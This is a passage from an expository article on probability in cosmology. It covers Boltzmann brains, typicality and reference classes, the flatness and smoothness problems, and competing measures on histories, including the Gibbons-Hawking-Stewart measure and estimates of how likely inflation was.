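where *S*<sub>r</sub> is the entropy of the radiation and *S*<sub>Λ</sub> is the horizon entropy of an empty universe with the same cosmological constant. As the total entropy increases, the most probable universe becomes flatter. If *S*<sub>g</sub> is a thousand times *S*<sub>Λ</sub>, curvature never contributes more than about a hundredth as much as radiation and dark energy do. Small irregularities lower the entropy, so smooth universes are favoured as well. Boyle and Turok (2022), in *Thermodynamic solution of the homogeneity, isotropy and flatness puzzles*, add ordinary and dark matter and let the cosmological constant vary.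 The entropy then favours a small positive constant.

This argument assumes that a universe's probability is proportional to its number of states. This is random selection by volume again, applied to whole spacetimes instead of initial states. Boyle and Turok find that smoothness is typical, which is nearly the opposite of Penrose's conclusion that it is extraordinarily rare. The results differ partly because Boyle and Turok consider only small departures from smoothness, whereas Penrose's maximum entropy comes from black holes. Boyle and Turok say that their calculation still has to include black holes and massive fields, and that they have only sketched the collection of universes over which they count.

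Another problem with the prediction for the cosmological constant is that, with the amounts of radiation and matter held fixed, the entropy keeps growing as the constant approaches zero. By the formula above, the radiation in the observable universe alone gives a gravitational entropy of about 10<sup>121</sup>. Halving the constant would raise this by nearly a fifth and multiply the weight by more than *e*<sup>10<sup>120</sup></sup>, so the weighting gives far more weight to values much smaller than the observed one. Unless the constant has a smallest allowed value, the weights have no finite total and cannot be turned into probabilities.

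The result of Abdalla and colleagues may also be a problem for this approach. They discuss a second interpretation of the sum over geometries, as an average over many possible theories. On that interpretation, as several other physicists have argued, each theory allows only one quantum state for a closed universe. Boyle and Turok assume that space is closed. If there is only one state, its entropy is zero, and counting states cannot favour one universe over another.

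## Observers produced by random fluctuations

Penrose's number would be a real frequency if something had shuffled the universe, as the motion of molecules shuffles a gas. In 1895 Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that this had happened, crediting the idea to his old assistant, Dr. Schuetz. He soon raised it again in a dispute with the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who had objected that a mechanical system with a finite phase space must eventually return almost exactly to any earlier state, so its entropy cannot rise forever.

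*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll 2017) describes Boltzmann's picture of a universe that is infinitely old and in thermal equilibrium as a whole. In this picture, a region about the size of our galaxy occasionally departs from equilibrium by chance and later returns to it. Living things can exist only in such regions, so they will find themselves in one however rare these regions are. They will also find that entropy was lower in the past. Entropy falls as the region departs from equilibrium and rises as it returns, but creatures living at either stage would call the direction of lower entropy the past.

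If Boltzmann was right, a single universe contains an ensemble of many regions and eras, and in principle we could count how many of them show a given kind of order. The resulting probabilities would be chances, and phase-space volume would be the right measure, as in the box of gas. We would not need to assume that other universes exist.

### Small fluctuations and large ones

Because a system in equilibrium spends time in each macrostate in proportion to its phase-space volume, the frequency of a fluctuation that lowers the entropy by Δ*S* is proportional to

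*e*<sup>−Δ*S*</sup>

For ten molecules in the left half of their box, the drop is about 6.9, which gives the same frequency as before, one in 1,024. With twenty molecules, the drop doubles and the frequency falls to about one in a million.

Arthur Eddington saw in 1931 that Boltzmann's explanation fails because large drops in entropy are so much rarer than small ones that a fluctuation should contain no more order than its observers need. He concluded that a universe containing mathematical physicists, his example of observers, should be as disorganised as their existence permits. Richard Feynman used this argument to predict that, if the order around us were a fluctuation, each new part of the world we looked at should be disordered. Astronomers instead keep finding more stars and galaxies, so Feynman concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation.

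Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo extended this reasoning in *Can the universe afford inflation?* (2004). They wrote that the most likely fluctuation consistent with everything you know is your brain alone, complete with memories of astronomical data, which appears briefly out of chaos and dissolves again. Physicists call such an observer a Boltzmann brain.

Carroll estimates how rare one would be in the far future, when the expansion of the universe has left almost nothing but a very thin gas of photons and gravitons. The event horizon gives this gas a temperature equivalent to about 10<sup>−33</sup> electronvolts per particle. To form a brain, a fluctuation has to collect the brain's energy from the gas, and each particle it removes lowers the entropy by about one. A brain of mass *M* at temperature *T* therefore requires a drop of

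Δ*S* ≈ *Mc*²/*kT*

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Carroll assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter. Their energy is about 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> electronvolts, so the drop is roughly 10<sup>66</sup>.

A fluctuation into the whole early universe requires a drop of about 10<sup>122</sup>, practically the full entropy of the empty equilibrium state. Lone brains would therefore be more frequent than fluctuations into a whole ordered cosmos by a factor of

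*e*<sup>10<sup>122</sup> − 10<sup>66</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup>

An ordered cosmos can hold many observers, but their number hardly helps. Carroll allows for as many as 10<sup>124</sup> in ours, which is only about *e*<sup>286</sup>.

The same arithmetic applies to our history. Egan and Lineweaver estimate that the universe's entropy has risen by about 10<sup>104</sup> since the beginning. A fluctuation straight into today's universe, with fossils of animals that never lived, would therefore be about *e*<sup>10<sup>104</sup></sup> times as frequent as a fluctuation into the early universe.

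These comparisons count states by volume and leave out how gravity gathers matter. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) argues that a measure that includes gravity favours brains in star systems, where matter has already collapsed into stars and planets, over brains that fluctuate out of a smooth state. This is a good objection to counting by volume in a universe that has stars, but it is less clear that it helps in the far future, when the stars are gone. Carroll similarly argues that natural selection is by far the easiest way to make a brain where a star already shines on a planet, but that a fluctuation from equilibrium would first have to make the star and the planet.

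Inflation might provide a more probable route to an ordered cosmos. *Cosmic Inflation and the Arrow of Time* points out that a small fluctuation in the field that drives inflation could grow into a region far larger than the one we see. One fluctuation would then produce many observers, with their bodies and planets. Whether these observers outnumber lone brains depends on how often inflation starts. In a well-known treatment by Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind, fluctuations into inflation are so rare that, according to Albrecht and Sorbo, lone brains are still more common.

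### Whether our universe lasts long enough

Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about as large as the observable universe. Both begin with low entropy, and so have the same number of ordinary observers, meaning those who evolve after this beginning. He puts this number between 10<sup>11</sup>, roughly the number of people who have ever lived, and 10<sup>124</sup>.

| | Lifetime | Ordinary observers | Expected Boltzmann brains |
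|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-lived universe** | 10<sup>18</sup> seconds, about the present age of ours | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>124</sup> | *e*<sup>−10<sup>66</sup></sup> × 10<sup>96</sup>, practically zero |
| **Long-lived universe** | *e*<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> seconds | 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>124</sup> | about *e*<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> |

The definition of a brain therefore matters very little. Using a kilogram of matter instead of a gram would increase the entropy drop to about 10<sup>69</sup>, and fluctuations would still dominate the long-lived universe. The outcome depends mainly on whether brains can fluctuate into existence at all and whether the universe lasts for an enormously long time.

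Our universe may be the long-lived kind. If the energy of empty space stays constant, space will approach a fixed temperature above zero and stay there, much like the eternal equilibrium that Boltzmann imagined.

One of at least two ways to avoid this problem is for empty space to decay into a state of lower energy before many brains form. The decay would begin in small bubbles. To outpace the expansion of space, at least about one bubble would have to form in each observable volume over a time equal to the present age of the universe. Carroll writes that at that rate, the chance of a bubble reaching the Earth within a century is about one in 10<sup>8</sup>.

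Carroll, Kimberly Boddy and Jason Pollack proposed the other solution. In quantum theory, empty space in the far future settles into a state that does not change with time, and they argue that nothing fluctuates in such a state. A particle detector there would register random particles, but no detector exists. Carroll admits that the argument depends on a disputed view of what happens inside a quantum state. The argument also fails if the universe has only finitely many independent quantum states, because the universe could then never settle completely.

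The problem is worse if even unchanging empty space can produce observers. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007) considers brains that exist only for a moment as vacuum fluctuations. These would outnumber ordinary observers once the universe's extent in space and time exceeded that of ordinary observers by a factor of *e*<sup>10<sup>42</sup></sup>. Brains formed from the thin gas would need a far larger factor.

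Cosmologists still use such counts to test their models. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) describes a universe that repeats forever, and requires each cycle to be short enough for ordinary observers to outnumber Boltzmann brains. A cycle lasting *e*<sup>10<sup>122</sup></sup> would be far too long.

### From frequencies to beliefs about ourselves

Suppose we know that most observers with experiences like ours are fluctuations. To conclude that we probably are too, we must also assume typicality, which is that we may reason as if we were picked at random from some group of observers, called the reference class. In the usual argument against long-lived universes, this class is all observers. A typical observer in such a universe would be a brain adrift in near-emptiness. We do not seem to be like that, so we probably do not live in such a universe.

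The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls his version of typicality the self-sampling assumption. He argues that we need something like it because, in a large enough universe, someone makes every possible observation. For example, faulty instruments and deluded brains somewhere report every possible temperature for the microwave background. We then learn nothing from the fact that somebody has made a particular observation, and can learn from it only by treating ourselves as a random sample of those who make observations.

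Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reply that nobody selected us at random from a population of observers. They imagine two theories of how life develops. One predicts a large population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere, and the other predicts none. Carroll puts the number of Jovians at a trillion. There were 6.57 billion humans when Hartle and Srednicki wrote, so a randomly chosen intelligent being in the Solar System would have about a 0.65 per cent chance of being human if the Jovians exist, and would certainly be human if they do not. Assuming that we are typical would therefore favour the theory without Jovians by about 150 to one, even before anyone had observed Jupiter.

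Hartle and Srednicki call the mistake the "selection fallacy". They point out that if noticing that one is human were like drawing a ball from an urn, the two of them would count as two independent draws, and the factor of 0.65 per cent should be squared. They instead judge each theory by the probability it gives that our data exist at least once, ignoring observers with other data.

They illustrate the rule with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and we observe red. Under an "all red" theory every cycle is red, and under a "some red" theory 100 of them are. If each cycle has a one-in-a-million chance of producing observers, someone is ten times as likely to observe red under the all-red theory, so our data favour that theory by ten to one. If the chance is one in ten, both theories make it practically certain that someone observes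 red. Our data then favour neither theory, even though nine in ten observers under the some-red theory see blue.

Don Page finds this last result unacceptable. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), he agrees that no physical process selected us, but thinks we should calculate as if one had. Otherwise every theory of a sufficiently large universe would predict our data equally well, and observation could not decide between them. In his example, one region contains an observer who sees one thing, and 999 regions contain observers who see another. Both observations certainly exist, but each observer has only one of them, so the probabilities of having them must add up to one. Page assigns 0.001 to the rare observation and 0.999 to the common one.

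Page shows why theories of very large universes need some rule of this kind to be testable. He calls it reasonable to assume that the 1,000 regions deserve equal weight, but he does not show that they do, or which observers belong in the count. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) tries to support typicality with evidence by having readers compare their own data with figures for the world's population. This works for humans because the population figures exist, but the paper has to use a thought experiment to extend the result to observers on other worlds.

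Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, defend typicality as a betting policy. They argue that we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to unless we have evidence to the contrary, because most people who follow this policy will guess right. In the Jupiter case they also use the self-indication assumption, which raises the probability of a theory in proportion to the number of observers it predicts. Someone who knows only that he is an intelligent being in the Solar System should then favour the Jovian theory by about 150 to one. When he learns that he is human, the odds shift back by the same factor, and the two theories are equally probable again.

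The self-indication assumption answers the Jupiter objection but creates two serious problems. Bostrom imagines a presumptuous philosopher choosing between two otherwise equally good theories, one with ten intelligent species and the other with ten trillion. The assumption makes the philosopher a trillion times more confident of the second theory, almost regardless of experimental results. Carroll notes that it would also cancel the penalty on universes full of Boltzmann brains, so anyone who uses it to avoid a hasty conclusion about Jupiter loses the usual argument against a long-lived universe.

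### How the reference class changes the verdict

Garriga and Vilenkin give an example in which the right probability depends on who is assigning it. Suppose that half of all civilisations have 900 citizens and half have 100, that nobody knows the size of their own, and that each has one astronomer who is about to measure it. The astronomer should assign a probability of 50 per cent to living in a large civilisation, because half of all astronomers live in one. An ordinary citizen should assign 90 per cent, because about 90 per cent of citizens live in one. They attribute the difference to what each person knows about their own position. They say that ideally the reference class should contain only observers with exactly the same information, but in practice cosmologists have to use wider classes.

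*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) gives a formula that shows how much a wider class of observers can matter. Under typicality, the probability of your data on a given theory is the fraction of observers in the class who have your data. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that two theories are equally plausible at first, and that you live on a planet and measure a microwave background of 2.7 degrees.

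| Number of observers | Short-lived universe | Long-lived universe |
|---|---|---|
| On planets, measuring 2.7 degrees | 10 | 50 |
| On planets, measuring something else | 90 | 50 |
| Lone brains with disordered experiences | 0 | 9,900 |

If the reference class is all observers, your data have a probability of 10/100 in the short-lived universe and 50/10,000 in the long-lived one, so the evidence favours a short life by 20 to one. If the class is observers on planets, the probabilities are 10/100 and 50/100, and the evidence favours a long life by five to one. Both calculations use the same two universes, with all frequencies known exactly, so the results differ only because of the choice of reference class.

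Neal concludes that beliefs about the world should not depend on such a choice. A reference class, unlike a prior, expresses no view about what the world is like. He proposes using everything you remember, including details as minor as your opinion of rice pudding, and comparing theories by how probable they make it that someone with exactly those memories exists. In the example, each observer who measures 2.7 degrees has some tiny probability ε of having all your memories. The probability that at least one of them does is close to 10ε in the short-lived universe and 50ε in the long-lived one, so the evidence favours a long life by five to one, without the need for a reference class. This is close to Hartle and Srednicki's rule, since they also want to use all the data.

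Neal restricts his method to universes that probably do not contain two observers with exactly the same memories. A universe that lasts long enough to produce Boltzmann brains would contain huge numbers of such duplicates, so Carroll adds that you should consider yourself equally likely to be any of the observers who share your data. This avoids the mistake about Jupiter, because your data already show that you are not a Jovian. But it still implies that in such a universe you are probably a fluctuation, because fluctuations would produce vast numbers of brains with exactly your memories, while ordinary history would produce perhaps one.

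One could define the reference class to exclude fluctuations, but Carroll thinks this "seems like cheating". Observers cannot check whether they evolved or fluctuated, so the definition would use information that none of them has.

### A belief that undermines its own evidence

Carroll concludes that no observation, including Feynman's test, can show that we are not fluctuations. The test is to look at the microwave background again, since it should be gone a second later if it were part of a fluctuation. Astronomers do still see it, but a randomly fluctuating universe produces more observers who falsely remember making this check than observers who really made it.

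Carroll rejects long-lived fluctuating universes for a different reason. Any grounds we have for believing in them come from observations, experiments and calculations that we remember. If such a universe is real, those memories almost certainly arose by chance, and we have no reason to trust them or the physics we derived from them. Following David Albert, Carroll calls such a theory cognitively unstable, meaning that a person cannot both accept it and have good grounds for accepting it. He says the theory might still be true, but that we should give it a prior of zero or nearly zero and look for a better cosmology.

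Carroll's argument gives a convincing reason not to believe that we are fluctuations. It gives a weaker reason to reject the cosmology, because that also requires the claim that we would probably be fluctuations if the cosmology were true. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) denies that claim. It argues that any observer without a prior preference for regular patterns would have to conclude that he is probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none. With a suitable general prior, observers who know that their universe is full of Boltzmann brains still regard themselves as ordinary, so the number of brains is no reason to reject a model. On this view, even complete knowledge of the frequencies does not determine what an observer should believe.

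Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees with Carroll's verdict on these cosmologies but finds it "a bit disturbing" to need a special principle. Page thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough if one can calculate the probability that each theory gives to one's observation. As he had argued against Hartle and Srednicki, if a theory spreads its probability over the countless other observations that Boltzmann brains would have, it gives ours a low probability. This argument again uses the wide reference class that Carroll had given up because of examples like Jupiter.

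Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, argue that the standard argument for Boltzmann brains uses only part of the evidence. A law of physics relates what happens at different times, so data about the present alone cannot establish one. Physicists also need records of how past experiments began. If they trust those records, they have strong evidence that they are not fluctuations. Otherwise, they have no reason to believe the laws that predict Boltzmann brains. Rovelli and Wolpert compare keeping the laws while discarding the records to convicting a man on one security video while hiding a second that clears him.

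### Which moments to start from

The same two physicists, with Jordan Scharnhorst, later found that this does not settle the matter. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, treat the entropy of the universe as a random process with no preferred direction of time. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the entropy at time *t*, then for any interval *k*

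*P*(*x*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> = *a* | *x<sub>t</sub>* = *b*) = *P*(*x*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub> = *a* | *x<sub>t</sub>* = *b*)

Given the entropy now, it is as likely to have had any particular value an hour ago as to have that value an hour from now. The process also works the same way at all times. We cannot infer anything about our actual history from it until we fix the entropy at one or more times, and the laws of physics do not specify which times to use.

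| Entropy fixed at a low value | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Now only | Entropy was higher in the past, and we are a fluctuation |
| The year 1000 only | Entropy has risen since 1000, but was higher before then |
| The Big Bang only (the Past Hypothesis) | Entropy has risen ever since |

The Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the Past Hypothesis therefore have the same form and differ only in the date at which they fix the entropy. Wolpert and colleagues fault both for using one date and ignoring other data we consider reliable. We know the present entropy at least as well as the entropy at the Big Bang, so good Bayesian practice is to fix both. Doing so rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, although for some values it also implies that entropy was falling just before the present. This result still depends on trusting cosmological records, which, as far as anyone knows, are reliable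 only because of the second law. Wolpert and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown that we are not fluctuations.

They also reject cognitive instability as a refutation. The unstable argument combines three claims: that our records are probably reliable, that if they are reliable we are probably fluctuations, and that if we are fluctuations they are probably not reliable. No set of probabilities satisfies all three, so at least one is false, but the contradiction does not show which.

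The year-1000 hypothesis is their example of a fluctuation that causes no instability. If the universe fluctuated into an ordered state in the year 1000, entropy has risen ever since, so the records of every modern laboratory experiment are sound and physicists can trust the laws they learned from them. But astronomers discovered the accelerating expansion from light they attribute to supernovae that exploded billions of years ago. Under the hypothesis, no supernova produced that light, and astronomers lose their evidence for the constant vacuum energy that made Boltzmann brains a problem for modern cosmology.

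## The flatness and smoothness of space

Space in the observable universe is very nearly flat, and the matter in it was almost perfectly even when the cosmic background radiation was released. Cosmologists have traditionally thought both features improbable. They can check this with a measure on histories, which assigns sizes to sets of whole histories of a universe under fixed laws. Under the best-known such measure, flatness is typical, but smoothness in the very early universe is extremely rare. Physicists have also used this measure to calculate how likely inflation was, and their answers range from about 10<sup>−78</sup> to nearly one.

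### The flatness problem

In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. They add up to more if space has positive curvature, as on the surface of a globe, and to less if the curvature is negative. For a universe that is the same everywhere, general relativity relates curvature to expansion through the Friedmann equation:

*H*² = 8π*Gρ*/3 − *κ*/*a*²

Here *H* is the expansion rate, *ρ* is the energy density (in units where the speed of light is one), and *a* is the scale factor, which grows as the universe expands. The constant *κ* is positive, zero or negative, like the curvature. Dividing the last term by *H*² gives the share that curvature contributes,

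Ω<sub>*κ*</sub> = −*κ*/(*a*²*H*²)

which is zero in a flat universe and at most about 0.3 per cent in ours today.

Expansion dilutes matter as 1/*a*³ and radiation as 1/*a*⁴, but the curvature term falls only as 1/*a*². The ratio of curvature to matter therefore grows as *a*, and the ratio of curvature to radiation as *a*². For curvature not to dominate today, its ratio to matter and radiation must have been below about 10<sup>−55</sup> in the very early universe. Robert Dicke and James Peebles drew attention to this problem in 1979, but Carroll notes that cosmologists did not treat it as central until Guth proposed that inflation could solve it.

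The figure of 10<sup>−55</sup> is a sensitivity that follows from the Friedmann equation alone. The flatness problem arises when people also read it as a probability, which is correct only if histories are evenly distributed over values of the ratio between zero and about one. Carroll points out that nobody had given an independent reason for this assumption.

The assumption also depends on when it is made. Suppose instead that histories are evenly distributed over ratios between zero and one today. All of them would then have had a ratio below about 10<sup>−55</sup> in the very early universe, so extreme flatness at that time was certain. The two distributions are uniform in the same quantity but disagree completely because they apply at different times. Helbig suggests that, because such parameters change as the universe expands, it can be more meaningful to describe a model universe by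 quantities that stay constant.

### A measure on whole histories

In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed a measure that avoids choosing a moment. Gibbons and Turok (2008), in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, say that it had to be positive and depend only on the dynamics, not on how someone divides history into moments or which variables they use. It also had to respect the symmetries of the theory without adding anything not already in the equations.

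The simplest case is a perfectly uniform universe containing one field *φ*, whose energy can drive inflation. The construction has five steps:

1. **Phase space.** Four numbers specify the state of this universe: the scale factor *a*, the field *φ*, and a momentum for each.
2. **Liouville's theorem.** The motion preserves volume in phase space, as it does for the box of gas.
3. **The energy constraint.** General relativity requires the total energy, including gravity, to be zero. This is the Friedmann equation in another form. It determines one of the four numbers from the other three, which leaves a three-dimensional space.
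4. **Histories.** Each history is a curve through this space. To count histories instead of moments, one chooses a surface that every curve crosses once, such as all states with a particular expansion rate *H*<sub>∗</sub>. This works for flat and negatively curved universes because their expansion rate never increases. Positively curved ones need more care. Each point on the surface then represents one history, and two numbers, *a* and *φ*, locate it.
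5. **The size of a set.** The size of a set of histories is the amount of flow through the part of the surface that they cross.

Gibbons and Turok compare the flow to a magnetic field. Magnetic field lines have no ends, so a bundle of them carries the same flux through any surface that cuts across it. Similarly, a set of histories has the same size no matter which expansion rate defines the surface.

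For a flat universe whose field has mass *m* and energy density *m*²*φ*²/2, the size of a small patch of the surface is, apart from a constant factor,

√(6*H*<sub>∗</sub>² − *m*²*φ*²) *a*² d*a* d*φ*

in units that set *c*, *ħ* and 8π*G* to one. Adding up all histories with a scale factor below some limit gives a total proportional to the cube of that limit, which is the volume of space. In a curved universe, a larger scale factor at the same expansion rate means a smaller curvature. Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, therefore rewrite the measure in terms of curvature, and close to flatness it becomes proportional to

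|Ω<sub>*κ*</sub>|<sup>−5/2</sup> dΩ<sub>*κ*</sub>

Histories with a curvature share between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup> outweigh those between 10<sup>−4</sup> and 10<sup>−2</sup> by a thousand to one. Those between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> outweigh the 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> group by a million to one. This pattern continues without end, so the total weight is infinite.

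Carroll and Tam find the same infinity in universes that contain only radiation or matter and never inflate, so inflation does not cause this result, even though it makes universes flatter.

### Almost all flat, or too flat to tell apart

Gibbons and Turok regard the infinity as a kind of overcounting. Two universes too flat for any observation to detect their curvature differ only in their scale factors, which have no observable meaning when space is that flat. Gibbons and Turok therefore set a small cutoff on |Ω<sub>*κ*</sub>| and treat all universes below it as the same, which makes the total finite.

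Carroll and Tam object that this throws away almost all the solutions. They accept that nearly flat universes look alike, but say that almost all universes are nearly flat regardless. They conclude that a universe chosen at random by this measure would be flat with probability one, and that the flatness problem does not exist.

The two pairs of physicists disagree less about flatness than this exchange suggests. Gibbons and Turok also find that the measure favours flat universes, although how strongly depends on their limit, and they call a flat universe "not so surprising".

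An infinite measure can't give probabilities in the ordinary way, by dividing the size of a set by the total. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, explain when it can still give an answer. A property has probability zero if it holds only in a set of finite size, and probability one if it fails only in a set of finite size. If the histories with the property and those without it both have infinite size, the measure alone gives no answer. Under these rules, near-flatness has probability one, because the histories above any chosen curvature have a finite size and those below it an infinite one.

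Under this measure, any range of curvature that excludes zero has a probability of zero, however close to zero it comes. If our universe has a tiny but nonzero curvature, it lies in such a range. The measure is therefore a good reason to stop calling near-flatness improbable, but it gives no sensible prediction of how flat the universe should be.

Other authors reached a similar conclusion without relying on this measure. August Evrard and Peter Coles argued in 1995 that the usual statement of the problem depends on an inappropriate prior. They found no flatness problem when they used the prior that expresses the least information about a simple universe filled with dust. Marc Holman argued in 2018 that near-flatness is no more puzzling than other coincidences on which life depends, and that the real improbability is the universe's uniformity.

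Helbig agrees that flatness is sensitive but not improbable. He rejects Hossenfelder's shorter answer that curvature is an initial value constrained by observation and that there is nothing more to say. Cosmologists discussed flat universes as a special case long before they measured the curvature of ours, so Helbig thinks the question deserved an answer. He argues that not all values are equally likely, and that the observed ones are not unlikely. This is a stronger reply than Hossenfelder's, but he acknowledges that it also depends on a choice of measure.

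### The probability of inflation

Cosmologists count inflation in e-folds. One e-fold is an expansion by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and inflation needs roughly 60 of them, a factor of about 10<sup>26</sup>, to account for what we observe. The set of histories with that much inflation and the set without it both have infinite measure, so the measure alone does not give a probability.

Schiffrin and Wald compare this with asking what fraction of the whole numbers are even. In the usual order, the fraction approaches one half. Listing the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, still includes every number exactly once, but the fraction approaches one third.

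Cosmologists get a finite answer by counting only universes below a certain size and then raising the limit. The result depends on when they apply the limit.

| Calculation | Energy of the field | Stage at which it compares histories | Probability of 60 e-folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbons and Turok | Grows as *φ*² | Near the end of inflation | About 10<sup>−78</sup> |
| Carroll and Tam | Grows as *φ*² | Before inflation | 0.99996 |
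| Carroll and Tam | Rises and falls as a cosine | Before inflation | 0.171 |

In the calculation that gives 0.99996, the field can start anywhere between about −470,000 and 470,000 in the units above. If its value is increasing at first, only starting values between −24 and 6 produce fewer than 60 e-folds.

The tiny probability comes from the same histories. Imagine two equally large groups of flat universes that all start below the same size. One group then inflates by *N* e-folds and the other does not. If we apply a size limit afterwards, an inflated universe stays below it only if it started smaller by a factor of *e*<sup>*N*</sup>. The measure grows as the cube of the size, so the fraction of inflated universes that we count is about

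*e*<sup>−3*N*</sup>

For 60 e-folds this is *e*<sup>−180</sup>, or about 10<sup>−78</sup>. Liouville's theorem holds throughout, and no history has changed. The late limit excludes most universes that inflated, because inflation made them large.

Carroll and Tam prefer an early comparison because it matches the informal idea that something set the initial conditions when the expansion rate was near the Planck scale, where quantum gravity becomes important. Gibbons and Turok acknowledge that most histories would inflate if the comparison were made early enough. They see no good reason to use that time instead of today to decide which universes count as distinct, and they note that their result from a late comparison hardly depends on the exact limit on curvature.

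*Measures in Mutlifield Inflation* (2016) describes a weakness in comparing histories at a late time. By the end of inflation, most histories have converged on a very narrow range of field values, so a distribution that is uniform at that stage gives them almost no weight. A distribution that is uniform at an early stage becomes concentrated on those values by the end. This explains why the early and late comparisons give different results, but it does not establish that the distribution is uniform at the early stage.

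Other responses change the calculation or the ensemble. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) finds a case, with the same kind of field, where the probability depends on the cut-off but is not exponentially small. *Attractors, Universality and Inflation* (2012) takes the factor of *e*<sup>−3*N*</sup> as a sign that the ensemble is incomplete, and adds universes in which the constants governing the field have other values. The resulting probability ranges over possible laws as well as possible histories, so calculating it requires a further distribution over those constants.

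Carroll later called the method behind the figure of 0.99996 faulty because its result changed with the surface on which he and Tam evaluated it. He and Grant Remmen replaced it with a measure for exactly flat universes, which they derived by requiring Liouville's theorem to hold among those universes alone. With this measure, they still expect a great deal of inflation if the field's energy can rise without limit, for example as *φ*², but relatively few e-folds if it follows a cosine. The expected amount of inflation therefore depends on the field's energy curve, which nobody has measured.

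### Why smoothness is different

The background radiation has almost the same temperature in every direction. In a universe containing only matter and radiation, two regions more than about one degree apart on our sky could not have exchanged a signal before the radiation left them. Cosmologists call the regions' nearly equal temperatures the horizon problem, and often say the problem is that the regions had no time to reach equilibrium with each other.

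Carroll thinks this explanation is misleading. He cites Sheldon Goldstein's observation about two boxes of gas that have never been in contact. If we fix their total energy and choose their combined state at random, their temperatures will probably be nearly equal, because such states fill most of the phase space. Equal temperatures are therefore no evidence of past contact. Carroll accepts this for ordinary gas, but in regions large enough for gravity to matter, most of the phase space consists of clumpy states. More time to reach equilibrium would therefore have made the early universe clumpier, so its smoothness would have been harder to understand.

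He and Tam instead ask what fraction of histories were smooth. Carroll and Tam treat unevenness as a sum of waves, or modes, of different lengths and directions. While the waves are weak, each evolves independently, and two numbers describe it: a strength *u* and a momentum *p*. The measure for one mode is

d*u* d*p*

This gives equal sizes to equal areas, with no concentration around zero like the one that made flatness typical.

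The strength of a mode has no upper limit, so the measure does not define an overall fraction of smooth histories. Carroll and Tam therefore consider only histories that were smooth to one part in 100,000 when the background radiation was released, and ask what fraction of them were also smooth much earlier, when particle energies were around 10<sup>16</sup> billion electronvolts. At the earlier time they count a mode as smooth if its density variation and its gravitational potential are both less than one, a very generous standard. To keep the formulas simple, they apply the one-in-100,000 condition when matter and radiation had equal densities, somewhat before the background radiation was released.

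Each long wave has a part that stays steady and a part that fades. The fading part falls as the cube of a time variable, *η*, that measures how far light could have travelled after allowing for the expansion of space. Between the two moments *η* grew by a factor of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and its cube by nearly 10<sup>76</sup>. If we plot density variation against gravitational potential, histories that fill an area of 1 at the earlier time fill an area of only 10<sup>−76</sup> at the later one. The later condition allows an area of 10<sup>−5</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or 10<sup>−10</sup>. The fraction for one mode is therefore

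10<sup>−76</sup> / 10<sup>−10</sup> = 10<sup>−66</sup>

Carroll and Tam count about a million modes, with lengths from the distance light could cross at the later time up to the size of the region we now observe. A universe is smooth only if every mode is, so the total fraction is

(10<sup>−66</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>−6.6 × 10<sup>7</sup></sup>

In nearly all the remaining histories, the universe began with violent irregularities that later faded, leaving it looking smooth. The calculation omits shorter waves, so it overestimates the fraction. A count based on entropy gives Penrose's much smaller number.

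According to Carroll, an advantage of this approach is that it uses only the classical theory of gravity in conditions where physicists trust it. It therefore avoids Earman's objection that nobody knows how to define the entropy of a gravitational field.

### Why inflation cannot change the fraction

Carroll and Tam argue that inflation can't make smoothness likely, even though it stretches space and flattens out irregularities. A set of histories has the same size on every surface, so we can define the set by what universes look like at late times and measure it there, without considering what happened earlier. The two moments they compare come at or after the end of inflation, so adding inflation before them doesn't change the fraction of 10<sup>−6.6 × 10<sup>7</sup></sup>. Since inflation leaves a universe smooth when it ends, at most this fraction of the histories that look right later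 could have begun with inflation.

A machine that rearranges packs of cards by a fixed, reversible rule has the same limitation. A million different starting orders always give a million different final orders. A new rule can change which starting orders end in the manufacturer's order, but it cannot increase their number.

Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov reject this reasoning. Gibbons and Turok report their argument that inflation does not preserve the measure, because it creates energy and entropy. The region that became our universe was also once extremely small, with room for far fewer waves than a large region has. On this view, there were few possible initial states, and smooth ones could have been a fair share of them.

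Gibbons and Turok answer that the total energy, including gravity, is always zero, and that entropy increases only in a large-scale description, while the exact motion remains reversible. Carroll and Tam add that if the laws are reversible, a small universe must have as many possible states as a large one. They imagine a universe like today's, but contracting. Each of its exact states must lead to a different state when the universe is small. Most of these small-universe states would be wildly irregular, and the usual theory of fields on smooth space could not describe them.

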